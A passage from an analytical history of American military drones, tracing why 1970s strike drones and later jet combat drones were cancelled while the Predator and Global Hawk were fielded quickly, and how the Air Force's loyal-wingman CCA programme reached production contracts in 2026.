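Seven weeks later a BGM-34A scored a direct hit with a Stubby Hobo, a glide bomb with a similar seeker. AIN also lists the Shrike, which homes on radar signals, among the weapons fired. The BGM-34B followed in February 1973 with a stronger engine and larger control surfaces, which let it fly with a weapon left under only one wing. According to Air Force Magazine, an operator could therefore fire, check the television screen to see whether the target was destroyed, and turn the drone round for a second attack. In November 1974 the Air Force flew six demonstrations for West Germany in German weather and terrain,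 and all met their objectives.

The Air Force considered sending the drones to Vietnam, and in January 1972 it asked Ryan how many could be deployed quickly, but none went. North Vietnamese crews camouflaged their missile sites so well that pilots flying overhead often could not find them, and a television camera could see no better than a pilot. The radio link also needed protection against jamming. Firing at an old van in open desert had tested the aiming and the missile, but not whether an operator could find a hidden site while the enemy interfered with the picture.

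Israel may have used the BGM-34A in combat. Clark writes that Israel fired Mavericks from these drones at Egyptian missile sites and armoured vehicles in the October 1973 war, and acknowledged doing so that December. Ehrhard's account of Israel's drones in that war mentions only Chukar target drones, which Israel used as decoys to make Egyptian radars switch on. If Clark is right, the concept lag for a drone that fires guided missiles was less than two years, and the thirty years between the early tests and the Predator are only the American delay. Clark's claim needs better evidence before it can support that conclusion.

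### The mock dogfight of 1971

Writers often cite another test from the same year as proof that a drone could beat a fighter pilot half a century ago. The best source is a 1970s magazine article, *The Robot Air Force*, which describes a staged fight over the Pacific Test Range in early 1971 between one crewed Navy F-4 Phantom and a Firebee with a remote flight control system. A later blog post, Isegoria's *As usual, nobody liked a smart robot*, instead describes two Phantoms, flown by Commander John C. Smith, head of the Navy's Top Gun school, and a wingman, and reports that the Firebee's developers had challenged Smith to shoot it down.

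According to the blog, an ordinary Firebee could turn at no more than about 3 g, or three times the force of gravity, while the modified one could hold 6 g for several seconds, close to what a crewed fighter could manage. The evidence for the aircraft is better than the evidence for its fight with the Phantoms. Lewis (2026), in *Firebee*, a video from the Air Force Research Laboratory, confirms that a manoeuvrable Firebee called the XQM-103 reached 6 g in experiments. A 1975 engineering paper, *Remotely Piloted Vehicle Technology Development Using the XQM-103 Research Test Vehicle*, describes the XQM-103 as a heavily modified reconnaissance drone for testing remote piloting. Neither source identifies it as the aircraft that met the Phantoms, and the retellings of the fight do not rest on an official report of the result.

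Even if the blog's account of the fight is accurate, a person on the ground flew the Firebee, whereas software flew the aircraft in later dogfights. The blog gives the modification's full name as a system for "Tactical Air Combat Simulation", which suggests that it was meant to give Navy pilots a harder opponent to practise against. Being able to dodge a Phantom on a test range was useful for a target, but a combat drone would also have had to find its opponent, get behind it and shoot.

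### Why the surge of the 1970s collapsed

At the start of the 1970s the Air Force had good reasons to be optimistic about drones. In July 1970 participants at a symposium organised with the research institute RAND declared remotely piloted aircraft feasible for almost every Air Force mission, from carrying supplies to air combat. Small, powerful electronics were expected to give a pilot on the ground a cockpit view. Drones were also attractive because Soviet air defences were improving and hundreds of American airmen were prisoners in North Vietnam. Two successive chiefs of staff backed them, and Tactical Air Command, which had refused the Fire Fly in 1962, competed with Strategic Air Command for control of its successors. By 1972 the Air Force was directing 14 of the 16 major American drone programmes, according to Ehrhard, but by 1979 it had cancelled all of its own.

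Navigation was the oldest weakness. The Lightning Bug's navigation system drifted by about 3 per cent of the distance flown, so a drone could end up several miles off course on a long flight, while a low-flying camera had to pass within half a mile to a mile of its target. LORAN, which fixes position from ground radio transmitters, was much more accurate, but Colonel Ward Hemenway, the programme manager, told Air Force Magazine in 1973 that an enemy could jam or destroy the transmitters. He hoped for better results from a $10,000 computer that would match the ground below against a stored map. Position-fixing became cheap and dependable only with the GPS satellites in the 1990s.

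Long-endurance drones ran into a different obstacle, air traffic control. Compass Dwell was a converted glider meant to listen to Warsaw Pact radars and radios for a day at a time. One version first flew on 31 August 1971, with a pilot aboard, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *August 31, 1971*, and the rival version stayed up for almost 28 hours. European air traffic controllers would not clear a pilotless aircraft to fly regularly near airliners, and the Air Force cancelled Compass Dwell in 1973. Its larger jet successor, Compass Cope, faced the same objection. Compass Cope's estimated development cost also doubled, to $156 million, and two aircraft were lost in tests. The crewed U-2 could stay up for only five to ten hours, against about 24 for Compass Cope, but it could carry the heavy radar-locating equipment that Tactical Air Command wanted, and controllers already allowed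 it to fly. In May 1977 a House committee removed the money for Compass Cope and recommended 35 new U-2s.

The most ambitious effort was the BGM-34C, a Lightning Bug descendant with interchangeable noses for reconnaissance, jamming and attack. All its configurations passed their flight tests, and the Air Force planned to buy 145, but the drones were expensive and slow to operate. Tactical Air Command calculated that it needed 18 drone sorties a day for jamming alone, which would take eight launch aircraft and 25 recovery helicopters and cost $35.3 million a year. A wing of 72 F-4E fighters cost $25 million a year and could fly hundreds of sorties a day. On those figures, a drone sortie cost more than ten times as much as a fighter sortie. A drone also needed 24 hours of work between flights, compared with three for an A-10 attack aircraft.

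In Vietnam the Air Force had accepted such costs because the NRO was paying and because American fighters controlled the air where the drones were launched and recovered. Neither would be true in Europe. Launch aircraft would have to fly close to the front, and helicopters would have to catch drones at 10,000 feet and 50 knots, well within range of Soviet missiles. In an exercise in Germany, the drones' sensors proved "marginally effective" under the usual cloud cover. The radio links could still be jammed, and the Soviet Union was far better equipped to do this than North Vietnam had been.

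Other weapons were doing the same jobs with fewer problems. Stealth aircraft could reach defended targets with a pilot aboard and no radio link to jam. The Air Force had proved stealth in test aircraft by the time it cancelled its drones, and went on to build the F-117. Laser-guided bombs and radar-homing missiles let crews attack from farther away. Cruise missiles flew themselves to their targets and did not have to return, so they needed no operator or recovery helicopter.

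The SALT II arms control treaty came too late to be the main reason the BGM-34C was dropped. President Carter signed it in June 1979, but a joint Air Force and Army study had already recommended cancelling the drone in December 1977 because of its cost and limited usefulness. The treaty limited air-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, and defined them broadly enough to include the BGM-34C. Once the Air Force had tested one with weapons, every drone of that type would count against American limits for nuclear cruise missiles, although it had no nuclear role. Ehrhard thinks the treaty removed any doubt about the programme's fate. The negotiations, which began in 1972, may also have discouraged planners before the treaty was signed.

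Congress also set drones back. Clark reports that the House appropriations committee cut an $8.4 million Air Force drone request for fiscal 1974 to $5 million, citing poor cooperation between the services and the $250 million spent on Compass Arrow, a high-altitude drone designed for flights over China that never flew an operational mission. Advocates had made things worse by promoting drones as cheap. RAND predicted that an attack drone could cost $200,000, at a time when simpler cruise missiles cost more than $1 million each. Every programme that went over budget made later cost estimates harder to believe.

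The last cuts came from inside the Air Force, over Tactical Air Command's objections. Headquarters reduced the five-year research budget for drones from $500 million to $150 million. Ehrhard blames the lack of a constituency as well as the technology, but budget officers had a strong case from the sortie figures alone. The Air Force moved money from the BGM-34C drone to replenish scarce spare parts for crewed aircraft. In March 1979 it disbanded its drone group at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona to speed up the EF-111A, a radar-jamming aircraft with a crew of two.

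## Why was the Predator armed within months while jet combat drones were cancelled?

After the Air Force disbanded its drone group in 1979, it had no drones in service except targets for more than a decade. Two very different kinds of American drone followed in the 1990s. The Predator was a light propeller aircraft that carried a camera and flew at little more than 100 miles an hour. The X-45A and X-47B were stealthy jets, built to show that a drone could attack defended targets or work from an aircraft carrier. The Predator had its first missile test and its first armed combat missions in the same year, 2001. The jets passed most of their tests, but none reached a squadron.

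The Predator was armed quickly mainly because commanders wanted its work done immediately and had no other aircraft that could do it all day. The jets were meant to attack strong air defences, which the United States hardly faced in those years, and crewed aircraft already had that mission and its budget. This explanation fits both cases well, but the Global Hawk and the Triton, two large surveillance drones, show that it is incomplete.

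### From the Amber to Bosnia

Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer who had emigrated to the United States, designed the Predator. In the 1980s his company, Leading Systems, built the Amber for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A simpler relative, the Gnat 750, followed. General Atomics, a San Diego company, took over the designs. These aircraft had long, thin wings and small piston engines, so they could stay up for a very long time on little fuel.

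The services showed little interest, partly because of the Aquila, a small Army drone meant to guide artillery shells with a laser. *Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017), a study of American drones by a retired Air Force general, reports that the Army had spent $1.2 billion on the Aquila by 1987 and that it worked correctly on only seven of 105 test flights. Congress then halved the drone budget and put the rest under a joint office that the Navy ran.

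The war in Bosnia created demand for long-endurance drones. Grant, drawing on the journalist Richard Whittle's history of the Predator, writes that in 1993 President Clinton was dismayed by how little his intelligence agencies could tell him about events around Sarajevo. Satellites passed over at predictable times, so Serbian forces knew when to hide, and cloud often blocked the cameras of the U-2 spy plane. A drone that could circle for a day and send back live video would leave no such predictable gaps, and cloud would block its view less often.

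The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began flying the Gnat 750 over Bosnia in 1994, but its controllers needed a direct line of sight for the radio link. In January 1994 the joint office gave General Atomics a $37.1 million contract for a larger aircraft, the Predator. The company had 30 months to build ten aircraft and three ground stations. The Pentagon set only a few requirements, according to Deptula:

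- The aircraft had to fly at least 500 nautical miles from its base and stay there for 24 hours or more.
- It had to operate between 15,000 and 25,000 feet.
- It had to carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors, including daylight and infrared video cameras and a radar that could make images through cloud.
- It had to send video and receive commands by satellite.

The Pentagon ran the Predator as an "advanced concept technology demonstration", which let troops try fairly mature equipment in real operations before any service had committed to buying it. The Predator first flew in July 1994. In the spring of 1995 it took part in Roving Sands, an Army exercise, where it photographed more than 200 targets and supplied 85 per cent of the imagery. From July to November the Army used it over Bosnia and lost two aircraft. The programme lag for reconnaissance was therefore about a year from the first flight,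 or a few months from the exercise.

The Air Force was late to adopt the Predator. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, reports that Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew the 1995 deployment and that the Air Force sent none. When Navy officers briefed Air Combat Command's staff on the aircraft's speed and range, the staff laughed. But General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted it. He told Grant that the 1991 Gulf War had exposed a shortage of battlefield reconnaissance aircraft, and that the Army was using the Predator badly. An Air Force squadron was controlling the Predators over Bosnia by September 1996. War Room dates the service's takeover of the whole programme to 1 October 1997, while Deptula dates full control to 1998.

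### Arming the Predator

During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, Predator crews could watch a target but had to describe its location to the pilot of another aircraft. The Air Force turned to Big Safari, the office that had converted Firebee target drones into spy drones in 1962. Big Safari added map coordinates to the video and fitted one Predator with a laser so that its crew could mark a target for another aircraft's bomb.

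General John Jumper, who commanded American air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war, took over Air Combat Command in February 2000 and pushed to give the Predator its own missile. Big Safari and General Atomics could use the Hellfire, which was already in service on Army helicopters. A Predator with a laser could guide it, so the crew could watch the target, mark it and fire without waiting for another aircraft.

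Arms control law was also an obstacle. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had given up land-based cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and an armed drone that took off from a runway could have been taken for one. The BGM-34C had faced similar doubts in the 1970s. According to Grant, the Pentagon's acquisition chief signed a memorandum on 21 December 2000 certifying that the X-45A complied with the arms control treaties. The memorandum's title also covers the Predator tests. The Pentagon therefore settled the legal question for both aircraft at about the same time, so treaty law cannot explain why only one of them entered service.

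A Predator first test-fired a Hellfire missile on 23 January 2001, and by that summer the Air Force had modified three aircraft to carry it. *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald's podcast series on why the US military bought the drones it did, describes continuing resistance within the services to arming the Predator. It reports that James Roche, the Air Force secretary, cut through the remaining paperwork after the attacks of 11 September.

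The Air Force sent Predators towards Afghanistan the day after the 11 September attacks. One of them fired a Hellfire in combat on 7 October 2001, the first night of the war. This was 257 days after the first test shot, a programme lag of about eight and a half months for the armed version.

Engineers had done the essential work before 11 September, so the attacks mainly changed how willing officials were to use the weapon and how many they wanted. Three days after the first strike, President Bush asked why the military could not fly more than one Predator at a time and said, "We ought to have 50 of these things." He praised the aircraft in a speech that December, and the next day Jumper, by then Air Force chief of staff, ordered the arming of every Predator. When the Air Force asked for money for seven more in 2003, Congress paid for 29. Without the attacks, the three modified aircraft might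 have waited much longer for a first mission.

The Predator was loud and underpowered, could not climb above bad weather, and had to fly higher over Afghanistan's mountains than suited its engine, but almost nobody there could shoot it down. Deptula, who commanded the opening air campaign, emphasises the time saved by having a camera and a missile on the same aircraft. Finding a target, fixing its position and attacking it had previously taken several aircraft many hours at best. A Predator could do all three in minutes, or its crew could wait for a better moment to attack.

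The Predator became even more useful from 2001, when the Air Force could fly it overseas from bases in the United States, through satellite links and fibre-optic cables, with only a small team abroad for take-off and landing. The aircraft stayed in the war zone when crews changed shifts, and Deptula estimates that this gave the Air Force three times as much combat power from the same number of aircraft. Demand still exceeded supply, and by 2008 the Pentagon and the Air Force openly disagreed about how many Predators the service should fly. The Air Force had bought 174 by 2011, and by 2018 it had replaced them with the Reaper, a larger and faster aircraft from the same company.

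### The X-45A and a requirement that kept growing

In March 1999, DARPA chose Boeing to build the X-45A under a 42-month contract that Grant puts at $110 million. The program would test whether a drone could destroy enemy air defences effectively and affordably, a mission that had killed many American airmen over Vietnam. Boeing built two tailless jets, small enough for six to fit in one C-17 transport. They could taxi, take off, fly and land on their own, though a controller could intervene.

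The two X-45A aircraft made 64 flights, starting with a 14-minute flight in May 2002. In 2004 one of them released an inert guided bomb, and later that year the two flew together under one controller. These tests came much closer to the aircraft's intended job than a first flight does, although nobody was jamming the radio link or shooting at the aircraft.

Meanwhile, the Air Force changed the aircraft's requirements and schedule three times between 2000 and 2002, according to Grant's chronology, which comes from a 2003 GAO audit. Under the 2000 plan, technology work would continue until 2007, when product development would begin, and units would have the aircraft by fiscal 2011. After the third change, the Air Force wanted delivery in 2007, with longer range and the ability to jam radars and attack air defences that appeared without warning.

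GAO assessed how the 2002 changes affected 15 technologies that the aircraft needed. None was mature in 2000, but GAO considered them all low-risk if the Air Force kept to its original 11-year schedule. After the changes, it rated one as high-risk, 12 as medium and two as low. Grant suggests that the Bush administration's enthusiasm for leaping ahead a generation in technology hurt the programme. That is plausible, since the requirements grew as the time available shrank, but Grant's only evidence is the coincidence in timing.

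On 31 December 2002, a Pentagon memorandum merged the X-45 and the Navy's X-47 into one programme, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System. The joint aircraft had to carry 4,500 pounds and circle for two hours over a target 1,000 miles away. The Air Force mostly wanted to attack air defences, while the Navy wanted an armed surveillance aircraft that could operate from a carrier. Combining these aims made the design larger and more expensive, and in October 2004 Boeing received $767 million to build three prototypes of a bigger model, the X-45C. Congress cut the joint programme's funding in 2005 because it thought the managers had not coordinated properly with the two services.

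By then Jumper, still chief of staff, was publicly questioning what the X-45 was for. He had done more than almost any other officer to arm the Predator, so a general dislike of drones is unlikely to explain his doubts. In 2006 the Pentagon's four-yearly defence review ended the joint programme and directed the Air Force towards a new long-range bomber and the Navy towards a longer-range carrier drone. The Air Force, whose priorities at the time included two crewed fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, cancelled the X-45C.

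Some observers think the Air Force moved the X-45's work into a secret programme, which Grant considers plausible. The service has since acknowledged a stealthy drone, the RQ-170, but the "R" stands for reconnaissance. There is no public evidence of a secret strike drone in an ordinary squadron.

### The X-47B, UCLASS and the tanker

The Navy continued alone, and in August 2007 it gave Northrop Grumman $635.8 million to show that a jet drone could operate from an aircraft carrier, where it would have to land on a short, moving deck among crewed aircraft. The X-47B first flew in February 2011. It took off from the carrier USS George H.W. Bush by catapult in May 2013 and made its first arrested landing there that July, catching the ship's cable with its tail hook. Soon afterwards an X-47B detected a fault in its navigation system and diverted to an airfield in Virginia, as its designers had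 intended.

In trials on another carrier that November, the aircraft touched down 26 times, including five arrested landings. By August 2014 it could share the landing pattern with crewed aircraft while keeping to the Navy's standard 90-second interval. In April 2015 it took on fuel from a tanker in flight, the first time a drone had done so autonomously. The Navy put both aircraft into storage that July, after spending more than $1.4 billion.

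The X-47B showed that a drone could operate from an aircraft carrier, which was difficult, but it never dropped a weapon and so did not demonstrate the strike role that the Navy wanted its successor to fill. Northrop Grumman had left the stealth coating and some mission systems off the first aircraft so that its engineers could concentrate on carrier operations.

That successor was UCLASS (Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike). In June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who approve the services' requirements, accepted the need for a carrier drone that could watch and strike. The Navy's early plans assumed heavily defended coasts. In December 2012 the council changed the requirement to an aircraft mainly for surveillance in undefended airspace, and soon it wanted 24 of them by 2020. Four companies received $15 million each in August 2013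 for preliminary designs.

Supporters of UCLASS disagreed about which aircraft to build. The vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Navy's aviation planners preferred an affordable surveillance drone that could enter service soon. Senator John McCain, the deputy defence secretary Robert Work and others wanted a stealthy bomber that could get through strong defences. One design could not easily satisfy both groups, because an aircraft built to carry light sensors on long flights gives up stealth and bomb load. McCain wrote to the defence secretary in March 2015 to press for the bomber, and Congress doubled the programme's budget to encourage the Navy. The Navy kept delaying its final request to industry, and UCLASS ended without a development contract.

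Crewed aircraft influenced this argument throughout. The Navy was buying the F/A-18 Super Hornet and planning to buy the F-35, and a stealthy strike drone would have competed with both, as well as with the fighter that would follow them. Space on a carrier is also scarce, and naval officers told Grant that adding a new type of aircraft, with its own spare parts, tools and mechanics, means removing something else from the ship. They did not think UCLASS offered enough to justify that.

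In the budget for fiscal 2017, the Pentagon and Congress replaced UCLASS with a drone whose main job is refuelling, and Boeing won the competition to build it with the MQ-25 Stingray. Super Hornets had been refuelling one another, which used up flying hours that the Navy wanted for combat. A tanker drone would take over that work and give the fighters more range, so fighter pilots had a reason to welcome it.

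The MQ-25 has been slow to field despite agreement on its mission. A Boeing prototype passed fuel to a Super Hornet in 2021, but in July 2026 GAO's annual assessment still included the programme among those under review, and no carrier squadron has yet used the aircraft for its intended purpose. Its programme lag is therefore at least five years.

### Why the outcomes differed

Comparing the Predator's eight and a half months with the fate of the jets is partly unfair, because the Air Force was only adding a missile to a drone it already flew, whereas the X-45A programme had to prove the aircraft, the weapon and the control method all at once. The Predator took seven years and nine months to get from its first contract to its first strike, slightly longer than the X-45 programme lasted from Boeing's contract to cancellation.

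Maturity does not explain everything, since the X-47B solved what most engineers regarded as the hardest part of its job and still went into storage. The more important difference is what each aircraft could contribute to the wars of the time. Grant cites a 1996 GAO assessment that the air defences of potential enemies posed no serious threat to American air power. Commanders therefore did not yet need the jets' stealth, but in Bosnia and Afghanistan they urgently needed to watch one road or house all day.

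The growing threat from China did not save the jet combat drones, at least at first. American intelligence chiefs were describing China's forces as a growing concern by 2012, the same year the oversight council shifted UCLASS towards missions in undefended airspace. The threat strengthened McCain and Work's argument for the jet drones, but it also strengthened the case for the F-35 and other crewed aircraft that could attack the same targets.

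The Predator's low cost also helped. The Pentagon's budgets for 1995 to 1997 included about $114 million for the Predator demonstration, which paid for development, 27 aircraft and six ground stations. The Navy spent more than ten times as much on two X-47Bs that could not be used in combat, though the two sums are not strictly comparable. A cheap aircraft was easier to buy before anyone had proved that it was needed, and its loss was easier to accept.

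### The Global Hawk and the Triton

This explanation fits the Global Hawk less easily, because the aircraft became very expensive and competed directly with a crewed one. It is a jet with a longer wingspan than a Boeing 737, and later models can stay up for about 35 hours at 60,000 feet. DARPA began developing it in 1994 alongside the DarkStar, a stealthy surveillance drone. Each had a target price of $10 million, and the two were to share a ground station.

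The DarkStar crashed on its second flight, in April 1996. It could fly for only 12 hours and carried either a radar or a camera, not both. The Pentagon cancelled it in January 1999, when its estimated price had reached $13.7 million, and kept the Global Hawk, which lacked stealth. It later made the same choice when it kept the Predator and cancelled the stealthy X-45.

The Global Hawk first flew in February 1998. In the autumn of 2001 the Air Force sent two of the demonstration aircraft to Afghanistan, about four years before it planned to declare the type operational, according to Deptula. The programme lag was no more than three years and nine months, and less if counted from the first useful pictures instead of the first flight. Over the next two years the Global Hawks supplied more than 15,000 images.

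The Global Hawk's price rose once it was in use. Grant gives an average of $71 million per aircraft in 2006 and a Pentagon estimate of $123 million in early 2015. The Pentagon planned to retire the crewed U-2 by 2012, but Congress and field commanders kept it because its sensors were better, although the Global Hawk could stay up far longer. Competition with the U-2 weakened the case for buying more Global Hawks, but it did not keep the Global Hawk out of service.

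The Navy's Global Hawk had a similar start. Northrop Grumman delivered two modified aircraft in 2005, and the Navy tested them in an exercise that November. In December 2008 the defence secretary ordered this demonstration system to the Middle East, where it began watching shipping in 2009, a little over three years after the exercise, and stayed for years.

The Triton, the purpose-built successor, took much longer. When the Navy chose the design in April 2008, it expected IOC in the summer of 2013, but the aircraft only made its first flight that year. Engineers had trouble with the wing and with fitting a collision-avoidance radar into the available space. By 2015 the Navy expected IOC in 2018, but it did not declare it until 2023, ten years late. Meanwhile, the Triton was competing for money with two crewed patrol aircraft, the old P-3 and the new P-8, though the Navy did not always favor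 the crewed aircraft. An admiral responsible for Navy purchases said in 2013 that the service had bought fewer P-8s because it was going to buy Tritons.

A drone could therefore enter service even if it was expensive or had a crewed rival. The demonstration versions of the Predator, the Global Hawk and the Navy's modified Global Hawk could do useful work in a current war without further development, unlike the X-45A and X-47B. The X-47B could land on a carrier, for example, but it was of no use to commanders in Afghanistan. Commanders came to rely on the Predator and the Global Hawks before the services had settled how many to buy, what they should cost or which crewed aircraft they might replace.

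## How did the loyal wingman get from first demonstration to production contract?

After the Air Force cancelled the X-45C in 2006, the armed drones it was known to fly worked mostly where air defences were weak. Jet combat drones came back as loyal wingmen, a less demanding role than the X-45 programme had planned for them. A loyal wingman, the kind of drone the CCA programme is buying, adds missiles or sensors to a crewed fighter's formation without risking a second crew, while a person nearby still decides what to attack.

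The Air Force first tried the loyal wingman idea in flight in 2015 and signed production contracts about eleven years later, in June 2026. The contracts went to the same two companies it had chosen to build prototypes less than 26 months earlier. Experiments before that provided methods and lessons, but neither production aircraft was developed from them. In December 2026, no ordinary American squadron had a loyal wingman.

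### Have Raider, the Valkyrie and Skyborg

Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory began with an F-16 flown by software, with a pilot aboard as a safeguard. In the first Have Raider flights, in 2015, the F-16 kept formation with a crewed leader, broke away for a ground-attack mission and then rejoined. The harder Have Raider II tests, which Lockheed Martin announced in April 2017, involved two weeks of flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The software planned a strike from a set of priorities, changed the plan when threats appeared, and had to handle equipment failures, departures from the route and a lost radio link.

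The flights showed that software could hold a wingman's position and replan a mission. They gave little evidence of whether a fighter pilot could supervise such an aircraft in combat, and no drone took part, because the F-16 had a pilot aboard. If Have Raider still counts as the first demonstration, at least eleven years have passed since then. Counting only uncrewed aircraft would make the starting date later.

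Kratos, a company best known for target drones, built the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which wanted a jet cheap enough to lose and set a target price of about $2 million to $3 million. The Valkyrie takes off from a rail using rockets and lands by parachute, so it needs no runway. It first flew on 5 March 2019, for 76 minutes. In December 2020 it flew with an F-22 and an F-35, carrying equipment to pass data between the two fighters, but the equipment lost its connection soon after take-off. In March 2021 the Valkyrie released a small Altius drone from an internal bay.

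The Valkyrie showed that a cheap jet could fly in formation with modern fighters, but it did not become an Air Force wingman. Its maker, Kratos, was not among the five companies the Air Force considered for the first CCA contracts. The Marine Corps adopted the aircraft instead, and a Marine Valkyrie flew with two Air Force F-35s in a 2024 test from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

Skyborg, the laboratory's next project, focused on software that could be moved between aircraft. On 29 April 2021 the software flew a Kratos Mako, an aircraft developed from a target drone, for just over two hours at Tyndall Air Force Base. It followed navigation commands and kept the aircraft inside its assigned area and within its flight limits. By the end of June the same software had flown a General Atomics Avenger, a much larger jet drone, and in October it flew two Avengers together.

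These were basic flying skills, far simpler than the practice dogfights that software later flew against a crewed fighter in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Skyborg's more lasting contribution was probably government control of the connections between software and aircraft, which lets the government buy the two separately and replace either. The CCA programme works this way.

### Two aircraft that began as something else

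The Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build CCA prototypes in April 2024, passing over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Both winners started from designs they already had.

Aviation Week describes General Atomics' YFQ-42A as heavily based on the XQ-67A. The company built the XQ-67A for a different laboratory project, a drone to carry sensors ahead of crewed aircraft, and first flew it in February 2024. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A comes from a drone meant to play the enemy in fighter pilot training.

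This head start helps explain the pace. The YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, 15 months after the contract by General Atomics' count. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. Anduril said it flew semi-autonomously from the first flight, with nobody on the ground steering it by stick and throttle. Neither flight tested teamwork with a fighter.

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss (General Atomics, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The new autopilot, which must handle tight turns without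 overstressing the airframe, had flown about 43 times.

Test flights of the YFQ-42A resumed on 21 May after a crash and a software fix, and the production contract came less than four weeks later. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the decision "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". It is reasonable to risk losing a prototype with nobody aboard to find a fault before the aircraft reaches a squadron. But fixing one fault gives little indication of how many others remain in such a new flight control system.

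### The decision of June 2026

The contracts of 17 June 2026 covered the first batch of CCAs, called Increment 1. The Air Force had let the three losing firms compete again, and Helfrich said that General Atomics and Anduril won because they could meet the cost and schedule requirements. The U.S. Air Force gave these terms and intentions:

- The contracts came four months ahead of schedule. The public deadline had been looser, a decision some time in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September.
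- The targets were more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all.
- Six firms joined a pool that can sell mission autonomy software to the programme for six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.
- Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, also received money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

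A competition between two prototypes usually ends with one winner. Keeping both gives the Air Force two factories and an alternative if one design runs into trouble, but it also means two sets of spare parts and two maintenance courses. The designs are also useful in different ways. The General Atomics aircraft can carry missiles inside its body, which keeps its radar reflection small, whereas Anduril's carries them only under its wings.

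The price of each aircraft is classified. Helfrich said the Air Force was beating its goal of less than a third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. Even at $25 million, a CCA would cost about ten times the Valkyrie's target price, so the drone the Air Force is buying is much less expendable than the one its laboratory set out to build.

### Aircraft first, software second

It makes sense for the Air Force to buy the aircraft before it settles the software, because airframes take a long time to build, software is much easier to replace, and waiting would leave factories idle. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned set of technical standards, is supposed to let any approved firm's software run on either aircraft. The Air Force can also buy licences from any of the six firms during the six years. It will pay the full fee only if operators find the software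 useful, which gives the winner a reason to keep improving it.

During the prototype phase, Collins supplied the software for the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI supplied it for Anduril's, so a single main supplier will probably mean changing the software on at least one type after pilots have started to learn how it behaves. Tactics worked out with one firm's software may not suit another's, since a drone that turns late or reports targets differently changes what the fighter pilot has to do. Skyborg's move from the Mako to the Avenger is encouraging, but it involved only simple flying, and nobody has publicly shown that air combat software moves between aircraft as easily.

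Helfrich described the first six-month phase as a chance for the firms to meet the criteria for initial operational capability "as best they can", which allows for software that falls short. If it does, the Air Force could receive finished aircraft that fly well but cannot yet do a wingman's job, which would not count as fielding.

### Missiles at simulated targets

In February 2026 the Air Force began flying the YFQ-44A with inert missiles under its wings to see how it handled, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon. In July the YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson told Military Times that the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First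 Time*, inferred from coloured bands in a photograph that it carried a live warhead. The spokesperson was in a better position to know, and the warhead mattered little in a test with a simulated target.

The YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile in November, also at a simulated target but from its internal bay. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the Air Force has now fired missiles from both companies' drones.

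A person decided on each launch. The Air Force said after the July test that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release one stays with a human operator. General Dale White said in the same statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that the drone can run through the steps of an attack autonomously, within limits that a pilot sets. That makes it semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions. The launches showed that the aircraft can release a missile safely and pass it data. The BGM-34A went further in one respect in 1971, since its missile hit a real target, though a parked van is much easier to hit than an aircraft.

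### The unit that is writing the tactics

The Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit in 2024, before either prototype had flown. The unit is about the size of a squadron, is headquartered at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and belongs to Air Combat Command, which prepares fighter units for war. Its job is to produce a "playbook" of tactics and procedures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

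In April 2026, about six months after the YFQ-44A's first flight, the unit's members prepared and flew the aircraft themselves at Edwards, with no engineer or test pilot at the controls. In July the unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to practise operating from scattered airfields. It flew them in the same airspace as crewed aircraft and simulated scenarios that will shape later requirements, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026).

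The experimental unit is starting unusually early, working out maintenance and tactics during testing. The Firebee squadron at Tyndall waited a year for its first launch, partly because it lacked trained people, and the early start should shorten that kind of delay. The unit's flights do not count as the end of either period measured here.

Teamwork with crewed fighters has come last. The FQ-42A was flying in formation with fighters by September 2026, but Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that real teaming trials were still to come. The defence site TWZ has since reported that an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time. If the pilot gave the drone a task, that flight started the CCA's programme clock only months ago.

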